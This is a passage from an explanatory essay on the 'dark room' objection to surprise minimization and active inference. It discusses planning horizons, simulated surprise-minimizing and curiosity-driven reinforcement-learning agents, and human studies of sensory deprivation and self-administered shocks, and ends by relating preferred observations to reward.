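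Sun and Firestone answered that the reply doesn't specify how long the long run is. They asked whether minds minimize expected free energy over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species, and complained that Seth and colleagues spoke only of "long temporal horizons" and "the future". Notions this flexible could fit almost any behaviour. Sun and Firestone had already granted that a dark room might be only a local minimum, where surprise is lower than nearby but higher than somewhere farther off. But they argued that without a specified time span, nobody can say when an agent should go through the greater surprise in between to get there.

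Whether a creature leaves its dark room can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose its preferred distribution gives "food" a probability of 0.6, darkness 0.3 and "no food" 0.1. In the dark room its surprisal is 1.20 nats a day. If it leaves, it will search for ten days without finding food, at 2.30 nats a day, and then have food every day, at 0.51. The search adds 11 nats compared with staying, and each day with food afterwards has 0.69 nats less than a day in the dark. Leaving therefore gives the lower total only if the creature plans at least 26 days ahead, so it stays if it plans for a week and leaves if it plans for a month. Its preferences and knowledge are the same in both cases, so an observer who can choose the horizon afterwards can explain either outcome.

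This creature needs no epistemic term, because information helps it reduce later surprise. But a long horizon helps only if there is something better to find. In the earlier example, darkness had a preferred probability of 0.5 and nothing else had more than 0.25. No discovery could bring that creature's surprisal below 0.69 nats a day, so if it minimized only average surprise, it would stay in the room however far ahead it looked.

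Defenders can reply that any particular model specifies a planning horizon. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries let their agent plan four steps ahead in the maze with the cue and twenty in a larger environment where it had to find a key and open a door. These models are precise enough to test. But they set the horizon to suit each task, and an explanation of why people leave dark rooms must also include what determines the horizon in people. One could estimate how far ahead a person plans from one set of choices and use that estimate to predict another set. Until someone does this, Sun and Firestone's objection still applies to the general claim about people, though not to the individual models.

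They also describe a case where a longer horizon makes the explanation worse. A terminally ill patient takes an exciting trip they have always wanted to take. The patient has little time left for better predictions to make up for the surprise of the trip, so an agent in that position that valued information only for its later use would have less reason to go than a healthy one. An agent that minimizes expected free energy might still go, because its score includes what it would learn on the trip, even if it could never use the knowledge. That fits the patient better, but the reason for going is then the learning itself, not a reduction in later surprise.

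## What do simulated surprise minimizers do?

In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton expected computer simulations to settle the dispute eventually. Simulations remove some of the vagueness, because anyone who builds an agent has to decide where its expectations come from, whether experience changes them and how far ahead it plans. Some simulated agents find a dark room and stay there, while others play Tetris, climb hills or explore. An agent's behavior depends on what it expects and on whether its surroundings disturb it.

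### A car that expects to reach the top of the hill

In the mountain-car problem, a standard test for learning algorithms, a car in a valley has to park near the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and colleagues set this task in a 2009 article for an agent that receives no reward signal.

Friston and colleagues first modified the valley by adding forces that depended on the car's position and speed, and adjusted these forces numerically until every path led to the parking place. In each of 16 trials, a random push displaced the car and the added forces carried it back. The agent could not act during these trials, but it learned how the car moved. Friston and colleagues then removed the added forces, switched off learning and let the agent act. The car backed up the far slope, rolled down and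 climbed to the parking place, where the agent kept pushing it gently so that it would not slide back. A simulated wind had very little effect, because the agent did not expect wind and its actions cancelled the disturbance.

The designers used a numerical search to find forces that solved the problem, so the agent had to learn a solution but not discover one. They also switched off learning, which kept the agent from revising its expectations in the ordinary valley, where an idle car comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is this agent's dark room, and only the precision of its expectations keeps it out. When Friston and colleagues lowered that precision in steps, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed, then wavered at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

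Baltieri and Buckley, who studied the dark room with a simulated active-inference agent, think the paradox comes mainly from an old assumption of computational theories of mind that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. The mountain car fits this diagnosis. It climbs because its model wrongly includes forces that the ordinary valley lacks. But giving up accuracy doesn't determine which errors an agent should have, since the same training could have taught the car to expect the valley floor. Accurate forecasts are also harmless if the agent keeps its preferences separate from them, as in the contaminated-water example.

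### Surprise relative to the agent's own experience

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent with no protected expectations. (The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning".) At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = \ln p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state it has just reached and $p_{t-1}$ is a distribution that it fits to the states it has already visited in the current episode. The agent learns by trial and error to make the total as high as possible, which means keeping its surprisal low over the whole episode. It also takes into account that each visit changes what will be familiar later.

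Suppose such an agent has observed darkness nine times and light once, and uses these frequencies as its probabilities. Darkness then has a surprisal of 0.11 nats, and light has 2.30. After ten more dark moments, the values are 0.05 and 3.00. Darkness surprises this agent less the longer it lasts, so the reply that a long stay in the dark is surprising doesn't apply to it. The agent closely resembles the one in the dark room objection.

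The surprise-minimizing agent still learned to do useful things. Berseth and colleagues tested it mostly in "unstable" environments, where disruptive events occur even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and placing them badly creates a different pile each time. The agent kept the board familiar by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Two agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise minimizer learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained to minimize surprise learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, while the novelty seekers jumped off.

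In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) also found that a surprise minimizer consistently survives for 200 steps in Tetris, and that minimizing surprise was a better learning signal than the game's reward.

Another of Berseth and colleagues' tests bears on the argument about long horizons. Enemies chase the agent through a house, and there is a safe room that they cannot enter, but the doors on the way to it are in different places each time. The surprise minimizer did not explore enough to find the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early in the episode in return for much less later. This supports the claim by Seth and colleagues that an agent can accept surprise now to avoid more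 of it later. It does not support their claim that the drive to explore comes with the theory, because here the designers had to add it. (The humanoid also needed a novelty bonus before it could walk well on a treadmill.)

The safe room is a kind of dark room, since the agent goes there because nothing happens in it. Berseth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a robot that builds a shelter from the weather, and that shelter is also a kind of dark room. Their results therefore do not refute the objection, but they show that it can take a lot of skill to reach or make a quiet place when the world keeps disturbing an agent.

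*SMiRL* includes a measure of how unstable an environment is. It compares the variety of states (estimated as entropy) under three policies: one that acts at random, one that seeks novelty and one that minimizes surprise. If the world is unstable, even random behaviour produces nearly as much variety as novelty seeking, but a surprise minimizer can reduce it a lot. Some of the results were:

| Game | Novelty seeker minus random | Surprise minimizer minus random | Sum |
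|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom (taking cover) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable environment. Berseth and colleagues expected their agent to do badly at most Atari games, including the last three here, because these lack the clear negative gap. But the sum combines the surprise minimizer's effect on variety with the novelty seeker's. In Gravitar the surprise minimizer reduced variety considerably, and the total is positive only because the novelty seeker increased it even more. In River Raid the surprise minimizer ended up with more varied states than random play, so it failed at its aim. The sum doesn't directly measure whether reducing surprise takes skill, which is what matters for the dark room problem.

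*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) extends the idea from simulations to real robots. It uses artificial evolution, with selection based on a measure summed over all members of the swarm. This resembles the selection for low surprise that Friston described in the dialogue, but the researchers chose the criterion, so the experiments cannot show that natural selection works the same way.

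### Quiet surroundings

Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may find a trivial way to keep surprise low in a static environment. Hugessen and colleagues tested this in a maze where only the agent moves. The surprise minimizer learned to stand still. An agent that maximized surprise explored the maze and consistently found the goal.

In a second environment, butterflies flew about at random and the agent could catch them. The surprise minimizer hunted the butterflies because each catch removed a source of change, while the surprise maximizer avoided them. Whether a surprise minimizer acts or stays still can therefore depend on its environment.

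Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, simulated dark rooms. Their agent could move among four rooms but see only a small area around it. Some rooms were empty, and others contained things such as lights that changed colour at random. The surprise minimizer stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall, almost exactly as Thornton predicted for an agent that works from raw sensory data. Fickinger and colleagues point out that SMiRL was meant for environments where the agent can see everything. Such an agent cannot reduce its surprise by looking away, but the agent in the fully visible maze still did not move.

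Whether an environment counts as quiet can also depend on details of the agent. In the Atari game Freeway, the player crosses a busy road. Fickinger and colleagues report that SMiRL got the best score of the methods they compared, which they attribute to the close link between low entropy and not being hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues report that their surprise minimizer scored zero. Neither paper explains the difference, although they used different learning algorithms. An agent that never steps into the road also avoids the cars, so both results are consistent with minimizing surprise.

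### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for prediction error has the opposite problem. It leaves the dark room, but if it finds a television showing static, it may never look away, because the next picture is unpredictable. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used this example in 2010. In the four-room experiment, the flickering lights distracted an agent that used random network distillation, a well-known method that rewards prediction error. That agent explored less than the one Fickinger and colleagues designed.

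Fickinger and colleagues also explain the trap mathematically. If every observation reveals which room the agent is in, the variety of its observations has two parts:

$$H[o] = H[s] + \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big].$$

The first part is the variety of rooms it visits, and the second is the average variety of observations within a room. An agent that maximizes their sum and can divide its time freely spends time in each room in proportion to $e^{h}$, where $h$ is the entropy of the observations in that room. Suppose three rooms are dark and the fourth has a screen that shows one of a hundred equally likely pictures. Each dark room gets a weight of 1 and the room with the screen gets 100, so the agent spends 97 per cent of its time there.

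Information gain removes this attraction by subtracting the second part, as in the previous section's formula for mutual information. In this example, that leaves only $H[s]$, which is highest when the agent divides its time equally among the four rooms.

This works only if the agent's model treats the pictures as noise. If the model treats each picture as a separate hidden state of the world, seeing it removes uncertainty about that state. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin again every second, an observer gains 0.69 nats of information about its current side with every look, however long they watch. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* calls this danger a "curiosity trap". Uncertainty about the next state can come from an incomplete model or from real randomness in the environment, and an agent guided by entropy alone would keep choosing actions with random results. One remedy is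 to reward information about fixed features of the world, such as whether the coin is biased. The observer then learns a little less from each toss than from the one before. Torresan and colleagues use a score that includes rewards of this kind, for what an agent can learn about the effects of its actions and about how states produce observations.

Seeking information gain solves the noisy television problem in theory, but to estimate information gain, an agent has to distinguish what it doesn't yet know from what nobody could predict. Fickinger and colleagues considered this a major open problem for large neural networks when they wrote.

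### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Since avoiding surprise fails in quiet places and seeking it fails in noisy ones, several researchers have combined the two. Fickinger and colleagues give one body two policies that take turns controlling it. The "Control" policy minimizes surprise during its turn. The "Explore" policy acts first, and its reward increases with the surprise Control then encounters.

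As Control and Explore competed in the rooms with flickering lights, Control learned to go to a dark room, and Explore learned to go back to the lights. Control then learned to lock a door, which made it harder for Explore to reach the lights. The combined agent visited all four rooms over the course of training. In three of four Atari games (all but Freeway), it also scored higher than the methods Fickinger and colleagues compared it with, although none of the agents had trained on the game's score.

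Fickinger and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the competition takes the agent to within a fixed number of steps of every place in its world. One assumption is that a dark room is always within reach. Control can then escape any noise that Explore finds, so Explore gains nothing by choosing noisy places. It can make Control's observations more varied only by sending it to different dark rooms, which leads the agent to explore.

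Hugessen and colleagues use a simpler arrangement. Before each episode, their agent chooses whether to seek or avoid surprise, and afterwards it scores that choice by

$$f = \left|\frac{H - H_{\text{rand}}}{H_{\text{rand}}}\right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the states it visited and $H_{\text{rand}}$ is the entropy that random behaviour produces. Suppose random behaviour gives 10 nats, seeking surprise gives 15 and avoiding it gives 9. Seeking then scores 0.5 and avoiding 0.1, so the agent comes to prefer seeking. The idea is that an agent which changes the entropy a lot, in either direction, must have some control over its world.

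The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris. In the butterfly environment, its behavior depended on how crowded the map was. On a large map with few butterflies, it hunted them and caught more than half in the main experiment. On a small map, where random movement already catches most of them, hunting and avoiding changed the entropy by roughly the same amount, and the agent learned to avoid them. Avoiding butterflies is consistent with the agent's objective but scores badly on the task, so Hugessen and colleagues' claim that the agent earns high rewards in all their purpose-built environments is too strong. In some other games, such as Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as one that moved at random, and controlling entropy did not reliably lead to good play.

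These agents escape both traps because they have an aim besides minimizing surprise. Control needs an opponent that tries to surprise it, and Hugessen and colleagues' agent also aims to influence its surroundings. This makes them reasonable designs for a robot, but they support the dark room objection's conclusion that an agent needs more than a drive to reduce surprise.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions and, optionally, of the states that follow, rather than minimizing surprise. It avoids death because a dead agent can no longer choose between actions, and it looks for food because food lets it keep moving. One simulation, with four rooms and food in a corner of each, gives no weight to the variety of states. Random events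 then have no value in themselves, so a noisy television would not attract this agent. Darkness would not deter it either, as long as it had space to move and enough food.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that agents based on the free-energy principle tend to settle into deterministic behaviour. They describe these agents as minimizing the distance between visited and desired states, so the result is less relevant to agents that also value information. A deterministic agent can still move around, for example by repeating a long route exactly.

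### An agent that prefers what it predicts

*FEPS* reaches the dark room from another direction. Its agent has a world model, which it trains by rewarding correct predictions, and a separate policy for choosing actions. While it explores, before it has a task, its preferred distribution is its own forecast of the next state, averaged over the actions it might take. The expected free energy of an action $a$ then reduces to

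$$G(a) = D_{KL}\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\,\|\,p(s' \mid s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the state the agent believes it is in and $s'$ is the next one. This measures how much the outcome of the action differs from what usually happens next. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\zeta G(a)}$. Active inference normally makes $\zeta$ negative, so the agent favours actions with the most ordinary outcomes, and *FEPS* identifies the result as the dark room problem.

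Suppose an agent in a dark room currently stays nine times out of ten. Staying always keeps it in the dark, and using the door always takes it to a hall. Staying then has a $G$ of 0.11 nats, and leaving has a $G$ of 2.30 nats. With $\zeta = -2$, the agent's new policy is to stay 99 per cent of the time, so its existing habit has made it even more likely to stay.

*FEPS* solves this by reversing the sign. With $\zeta = 2$, the agent in this example leaves 99 per cent of the time. Once it has explored enough, its designers give it a target observation as its preference, and the agent plans how to reach it. In tests on a timed-response task and navigation in a grid that the agent could only partly observe, the agents learned to distinguish situations that looked the same and worked out the best policy for any target.

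Reversing the sign makes the agent explore, but the agent is then maximizing expected free energy, so the result doesn't show that minimizing it leads to exploration. According to *FEPS*, the same reversal makes an agent with ordinary preferences keep to the part of its world that it knows instead. Whether minimizing or maximizing expected free energy produces curiosity therefore depends on the preferred distribution that the designers chose.

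In the example above, the agent also knows exactly where the door leads, and goes through it because it rarely does so. It is attracted to unusual outcomes as much as to unknown ones. The advantage is that the agent is not drawn to noise. If one door leads to a room full of flickering lights and another to a quiet room, and the agent uses both equally often, the noisy room scores no higher.

### Four ways to specify a preference

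In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues used the nine-square grid described earlier to compare four ways of setting an agent's preferences. The grid is as quiet as the maze in which the surprise minimizer stood still, but all four kinds of agent learned to cross it. Their preferences, unlike the surprise minimizer's, did not simply follow their experience.

The agents' preferences differed in two ways. They were either "hard", with nearly all the probability on one square, or "soft", with the probability spread over several squares according to their distance from the goal. Some agents also had an intermediate goal for each step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. Only six of the 256 possible plans led to the goal.

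| Preference | With a goal for each step | With only the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | All agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower to learn, with a drop around episode 50; on the goal square 14.2% of the time |
| Soft | Slower, with some failures even after episode 17 | Slower to learn, with a sharper drop around episode 50; on the goal square 15% of the time |

The goal is four moves away and an episode has five steps, so an agent can be on the goal square at most 20 per cent of the time. The difference between 14.2 and 15 per cent is small, and with ten agents of each kind it is risky to conclude that soft preferences are better when there are no intermediate goals. The effect of the intermediate goals is much clearer.

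Agents with only a final goal sometimes rated a plan that failed above one that worked. They usually reached the goal anyway because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended each move and took the move with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan. So two agents with the same preferences and knowledge can behave differently if they turn plans into actions in different ways.

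The agents with intermediate goals mostly settled on a single route, while those with only a final goal discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that discovering all six might help the agents if something blocked one.

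## What do people do in dull and in surprising surroundings?

The dark room objection assumes that people do not look for a dull, predictable place and stay there. Researchers have tested something close to this assumption by putting volunteers in monotonous rooms. In the longest studies, people found the experience unpleasant, but many stayed as long as the researchers asked. The best-known results have more than one explanation.

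### Students who got paid to do nothing

In a study published in 1954, the psychologists Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University in Montreal hired 22 male students to lie on a comfortable bed in a small, lit room. The students wore goggles that let in light but no shapes, and gloves and cardboard cuffs that dulled their sense of touch. They heard little except the hum of fans and an air conditioner. They had breaks for meals and the toilet. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* gives the pay as $20 a day. The students' input hardly varied, which is what the objection requires, even though the room was lit.

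The students could stay as long as they were willing. Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966), in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, describe them as surprisingly unwilling to continue, and so short of stimulation that they wanted even inane kinds. *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* gives the longest stay in this line of research as six days. Students who left gave up $20 a day for doing nothing, so their leaving is better evidence of how much they disliked it than anything they said afterwards.

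The students also had vivid visions and did worse on mental tests. Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that such effects came partly from the way researchers treated their volunteers. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Each had two comfortable chairs and a sandwich, and could hear birds and traffic outside. Beforehand, ten students met an experimenter in a white coat, saw a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", signed a release form and learned that they could press a red alarm button to be let out. The other ten were told that they were a control group. Although both groups stayed in the same room, they differed on several tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation.

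A defender of surprise minimization might welcome this result, because the same surroundings affected people differently depending on what they expected. But the students may have done what they thought the experimenter wanted. The result also makes it harder to interpret early departures from such studies, since a panic button suggests to people that they will want to leave.

### Four days in the dark

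Myers and colleagues tested something closer to a literal dark room. At an army base in Monterey, California, they showed 551 soldiers a set of dark, soundproof cubicles and asked each man privately whether he would spend four days in one. They chose 176 of the 401 volunteers at random for the cubicles and an equal number to live nearly normally as controls. A man in a cubicle could ask to leave at any time.

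All the soldiers in the cubicles found the experience unpleasant, and more than a third asked to leave early. They were bored, lost track of time and had trouble telling sleep from waking. They also grew more restless by day as the isolation went on, and those who became very restless were likely to ask for release soon afterwards. For the simulated surprise minimizer described earlier, darkness becomes less surprising the longer it lasts, because its expectations come from its recent experience. If the soldiers were minimizing surprise, they must have been doing so relative to expectations that persisted through days of darkness.

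However, the cubicles deprived the men of light, sound, company and freedom of movement all at once. A man might have left because he was lonely or wanted to go for a walk, so the comparison with the controls does not show that monotony alone drives people out. Most of the men stayed for the full four days, but this does not show that people in general like the dark, because the men had agreed to stay and the volunteers were more venturesome than those who declined.

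In the study, the isolated men wanted to hear structured or meaningful sounds more than the controls did, but meaningless noise annoyed them more than it annoyed the controls. An agent that valued varied input for its own sake should have welcomed the noise too. The finding fits an agent that wants information, but loneliness could also explain it, because the men may have wanted to hear a voice.

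Other people choose darkness and silence. Some go on retreats in dark rooms, and others pay to float in tanks of warm water, which is close to a technique that Orne and Scheibe list among the early methods of sensory deprivation. Their visits are a problem for the view that monotony is always unpleasant, but less so for the earlier claim that only long stays in the dark are surprising. These people normally expect to leave after a fixed time, so their visits don't support the idea that people want to live in such places.

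### Alone with a shock button

Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) used much shorter stays in *Just think*. In most of their 11 studies, students sat alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes, without phones or anything to write with, and had to entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six studies, their enjoyment averaged 5.12 on a nine-point scale. When other students did the same at home, 32 per cent admitted to cheating by getting up or using something like a phone or music. In another comparison, students who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated their enjoyment at 6.87, compared with 3.20 for those who could only think.

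In the best-known of these studies, students first received an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another one. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that let them shock themselves again. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid the shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once. One man pressed it 190 times. Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they preferred pain.

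Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reanalysed the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. More than half of the 42 students never pressed the button. The midpoint of the enjoyment scale was labelled "somewhat enjoyable", so an average rating near it does not show that people disliked thinking. Those who said they would pay to avoid the shock had rated it only slightly unpleasant, at 4.12 on a scale where 5 was neutral. In their own explanations, 14 of the 18 students who shocked themselves mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and four mentioned boredom. Twelve described their thoughts during the session as pleasant.

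In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied that they had begun with a similar view but gave it up because people did not much enjoy thinking, even with time to choose their topics in advance. That is a fair defence of the ratings, but it doesn't explain why someone would press the button. Students who pressed it had not enjoyed the session any less than those who didn't.

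In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) tested the explanations against each other in four experiments with 254 people. They adjusted the shock for each person so that it was slightly painful. If people press the button to escape from thinking, they should choose the mildest distraction available. If they want a thrill, they should choose strong shocks, and if they want to resolve uncertainty, they should choose a shock of unknown strength.

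| Experiment | What people could press | Share who shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild, familiar, strong or random shock | 88.6% |
| 2 | The same, after trying every button | 79.7% |
| 3 | No shock, mild, medium or strong shock | 88.2% |
| 4 | One shock button, with or without help in thinking of pleasant or unpleasant things | 59.3% |

In the third experiment, nearly everyone chose at least one shock, even though they could have distracted themselves with a button that did nothing. In the fourth, which lasted only six minutes, people with pleasant topics to think about were not significantly less likely to shock themselves than people with unpleasant ones. These results are evidence against the idea that people shocked themselves mainly to escape thinking. People in the third experiment waited 47 seconds on average before their first press and pressed most often in the first few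 minutes. If boredom were the main reason, they should have pressed more as the session went on.

Eder and colleagues think curiosity explains the behaviour better. Most people in the first experiment tried every kind of shock, and a smaller share shocked themselves in the second, when they already knew how each shock felt. But the evidence for that drop is weaker than reported, because the p-value of 0.026 appears to have been calculated as if the first experiment's 88.6 per cent were exact. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises it to about 0.13. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 in the first experiment to 22 in the second, although people had less left to find out.

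Eder and colleagues suggest that some of those people may have been testing how much they could take. A 2016 experiment by Hsee and Ruan, which Eder and colleagues describe, provides better evidence for curiosity. People waiting in a room could click prank pens that were certain to shock them, certain not to, or might do either. They clicked the uncertain pens most often. However, people in Eder and colleagues' first two experiments showed no preference for the random button, so uncertainty does not always attract people.

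These people were told to stay in the room, so we can't tell whether they would have left. Their behavior does show that some people in a dull room will make something happen, even when it hurts. Anyone who holds that people expect to avoid pain has to explain what outweighs that expectation.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Clark, in *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, describes experiments in which Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed infants of seven and eight months sequences of events and recorded when they looked away. The infants were most likely to look away when an event's complexity, measured as its surprisal, was very low or very high, and they watched longest when it was in between. If people simply wanted more stimulation, the infants should have preferred the most surprising events.

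Looking away from a dull event is a small version of leaving a dark room. An infant that only wanted unsurprising input would have kept watching the most predictable events, and one that only wanted surprises would have watched the least predictable ones. Clark thinks a taste for "just-novel-enough" things would give an agent information well suited to improving its model of the world. He suggests that evolution and learning install such tastes as policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The simplest such policy makes a state less valuable the longer the agent stays in it.

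The looking times alone do not show that infants keep track of how much they are learning. An infant might look away from a complicated sequence because it is too tiring to follow, and from a simple one because it has become familiar. Looking times could then be longest for sequences of intermediate complexity even if the infant was not seeking to learn.

### Pleasure in falling error

One version of predictive processing predicts that people prefer moderately surprising surroundings. It holds that people enjoy reducing their prediction error rather than having little of it, and that they enjoy it most when the error falls faster than they expected. Sander Van de Cruys set out an account of this kind in a 2017 essay, *Affective value in the predictive mind*. He and his colleagues later used it as an additional reply to the dark room objection. They say that people take up a goal more readily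 when they are doing better than expected at reducing error, and that people also expect their errors to keep falling, which makes them prefer rich surroundings to dark rooms.

One way to write this is

$$v_t = (e_{t-1} - e_t) - \hat{r},$$

where $e_t$ is the person's average surprisal at time $t$, measured against their forecast, $\hat{r}$ is how much they expected it to fall, and $v_t$ is how good the change feels. Suppose someone expects a fall of 0.30 nats each time they repeat an activity, and they hear a new tune whose surprisal halves with each hearing:

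| Hearing | Surprisal | Fall since the last hearing | Fall beyond what they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.20 | – | – |
| Second | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Fifth | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The listener enjoys the tune until the fourth hearing and is ready for another one by the fifth. A dark room has no surprisal to reduce, so it scores −0.30 every time. A television showing static has plenty of surprisal, but the listener can never learn to predict it, so it also scores −0.30. The account therefore doesn't predict that people will get stuck on either one, and it explains why infants would look away from events that are too simple or too complex.

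However, the account has to count only the reductions in error that come from learning to predict the same activity better, and not those that come from moving to an easier one. Otherwise, someone who walks from a busy street with a surprisal of 3.20 nats into a dark room with none gets an immediate fall of 3.20, which is better than anything the tune offers. If rises in error count against the agent, a trip in and out of the room adds up to zero apart from the expected falls. If rises don't count, the agent could keep gaining by going in and out repeatedly.

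There is also a problem with $\hat{r}$. If the listener learned to forecast each fall in error correctly, every fall would be as large as expected and nothing would feel good or bad. Someone who spent long enough in a dark room would likewise come to expect no progress there and stop minding the lack of it. Van de Cruys and colleagues' expectation that errors will keep falling prevents this only if it stays optimistic through a long period without progress, like the earlier expectation of a full stomach.

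### Plot twists and rollercoasters

Art seems to be a good case for this account, since artists often set up an expectation and then upset it. A reader of Clark's post, John Poland, asked why people enjoy plot twists and unexpected turns in music if their brains work to avoid prediction error. Another, Elmarie Venter, suggested that a twist causes the viewer mental stress, and that more stress brings more relief when the story resolves it. Clark was unsure that high prediction error is stressful in itself, because the visual system can produce a lot of it without stress before settling on an interpretation. He thought that errors that stay unresolved might be stressful.

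The account based on falling error does not require the stress. A viewer who learns that the narrator was the murderer has to rethink the whole story, and many details that made little sense suddenly fit. Error falls rapidly because the viewer now has a better model of the same film. Clark adds that cultures train people to expect novelty in art, literature and science, so audiences look for it. This helps explain why different audiences want different amounts of novelty.

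Rollercoasters are harder to explain. The rider's prediction error may rise in the drop and fall when the track levels out, but it falls because the ride has become gentler, not necessarily because the rider has learned anything. The restriction that kept the agent out of the dark room therefore rules out this relief as a source of pleasure. A defender can say that riders learn something else, such as how their own bodies react to fear. If so, people should lose interest in a ride once they know it well. Some do, but others go back to the same rollercoaster because they know it.

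Schwartenbeck and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their formal account could not yet explain every aspect of activities such as appreciating fine art. Seth and colleagues, quoted by Sun and Firestone, say that their approach may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, but they call such behaviour rare and point to their success with eye movements. Sun and Firestone object that people care much more about art, adventure and helping others than about how their eyes move.

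### The reread poem and the last adventure

Sun and Firestone's strongest example against any account based on learning is that people reread a cherished poem and replay a favourite song although they know every word. In the tune example, the surprisal at the tenth hearing would be less than 0.01 nats, so almost no error is left to reduce.

A poem last read ten years ago can be partly new to readers who have forgotten some of it, or who notice something different because they have changed. But people also reread poems they can recite. Clark's rule that a state loses value while the agent stays in it would explain why someone who has played a song six times in a row switches it off and, if the value recovers, why they come back to it next week. It does not explain why they come back to that song rather than an equally familiar one they never liked.

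The account better explains the terminally ill patient's trip, discussed earlier. If falling error feels good when it happens, the patient doesn't need to live long enough to benefit from better predictions. But the patient could also reduce errors by doing puzzles in bed. People save their strength for a particular trip they have wanted for years, and the rate at which their errors fall doesn't explain why they want that one. A patient who wanted to spend the same weeks at home with their family would be even harder to explain, because home is the place they can predict best.

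Sun and Firestone quote Clark, who regards people's drive to realize themselves as the most challenging form of the dark room problem. A defender of surprise minimization can answer that people also expect to be a certain kind of person or to have led a certain kind of life. On this view, the patient takes the trip because they have always expected to see Patagonia. But this returns to the first reply and no longer explains adventure by falling prediction error alone.

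### Learning, curiosity or reward?

The human evidence fits the account based on falling error, but it fits plain curiosity nearly as well. An agent that values information gain would also ignore the dark room and the static, and would lose interest in the tune as it learned it. Both accounts roughly predict the infants' looking times, the soldiers' wish for meaningful sounds and the decline in shocks over a session. The isolation and shock studies did not measure how well people could predict what came next, so nobody can check whether their enjoyment tracked the fall in their errors.

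The two accounts differ over the effect of expected progress. Suppose two groups learn the same card game at the same speed, but one has heard that most people learn it in five minutes and the other that most people need an hour. Both gain the same information about the game. If pleasure depends on doing better than expected, the second group should enjoy the game more and choose to play longer.

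That result would still fit a theory of reward in which people like getting better at things and are especially pleased when a reward exceeds their expectations. To separate the effect of falling prediction error from that of success, researchers could use a rigged game in which players learn to predict their losses increasingly well but never lose any less. Someone who plays for winnings should give up as soon as they recognize the pattern, whereas someone who enjoys falling error should keep playing while their predictions improve and stop when they can predict every loss.

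## Are preferred observations reward under another name?

The rigged card game separates reward from falling prediction error because the error is relative to the player's forecast. Surprise relative to the preferred distribution $p^*(o)$ is much harder to separate from reward. For a player who prefers to win, a win is rewarding and also has low surprisal under $p^*(o)$, and nobody could design a game that offered one without the other. Critics suspect that "preferred observation" is a new name for reward. If so, the reply that a dark room surprises people means only that people find it unrewarding.

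### Translating between preference and reward

To make the charge exact, take an agent's preferred distribution and define the reward for each observation as $r(o) = \ln p^*(o)$. The agent's pragmatic value is then its expected reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[r(o)\big].$$

The translation also works in the other direction. Given any bounded reward over a finite set of observations, one can exponentiate the rewards and divide by their sum to get a preferred distribution:

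$$p^*(o) = \frac{e^{r(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{r(o')}}.$$

For example, suppose an animal gets a reward of 2 for food, 1 for darkness and 0 for an empty field. The preferred probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These are the original rewards minus 2.41, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the ranking of plans with the same number of steps.

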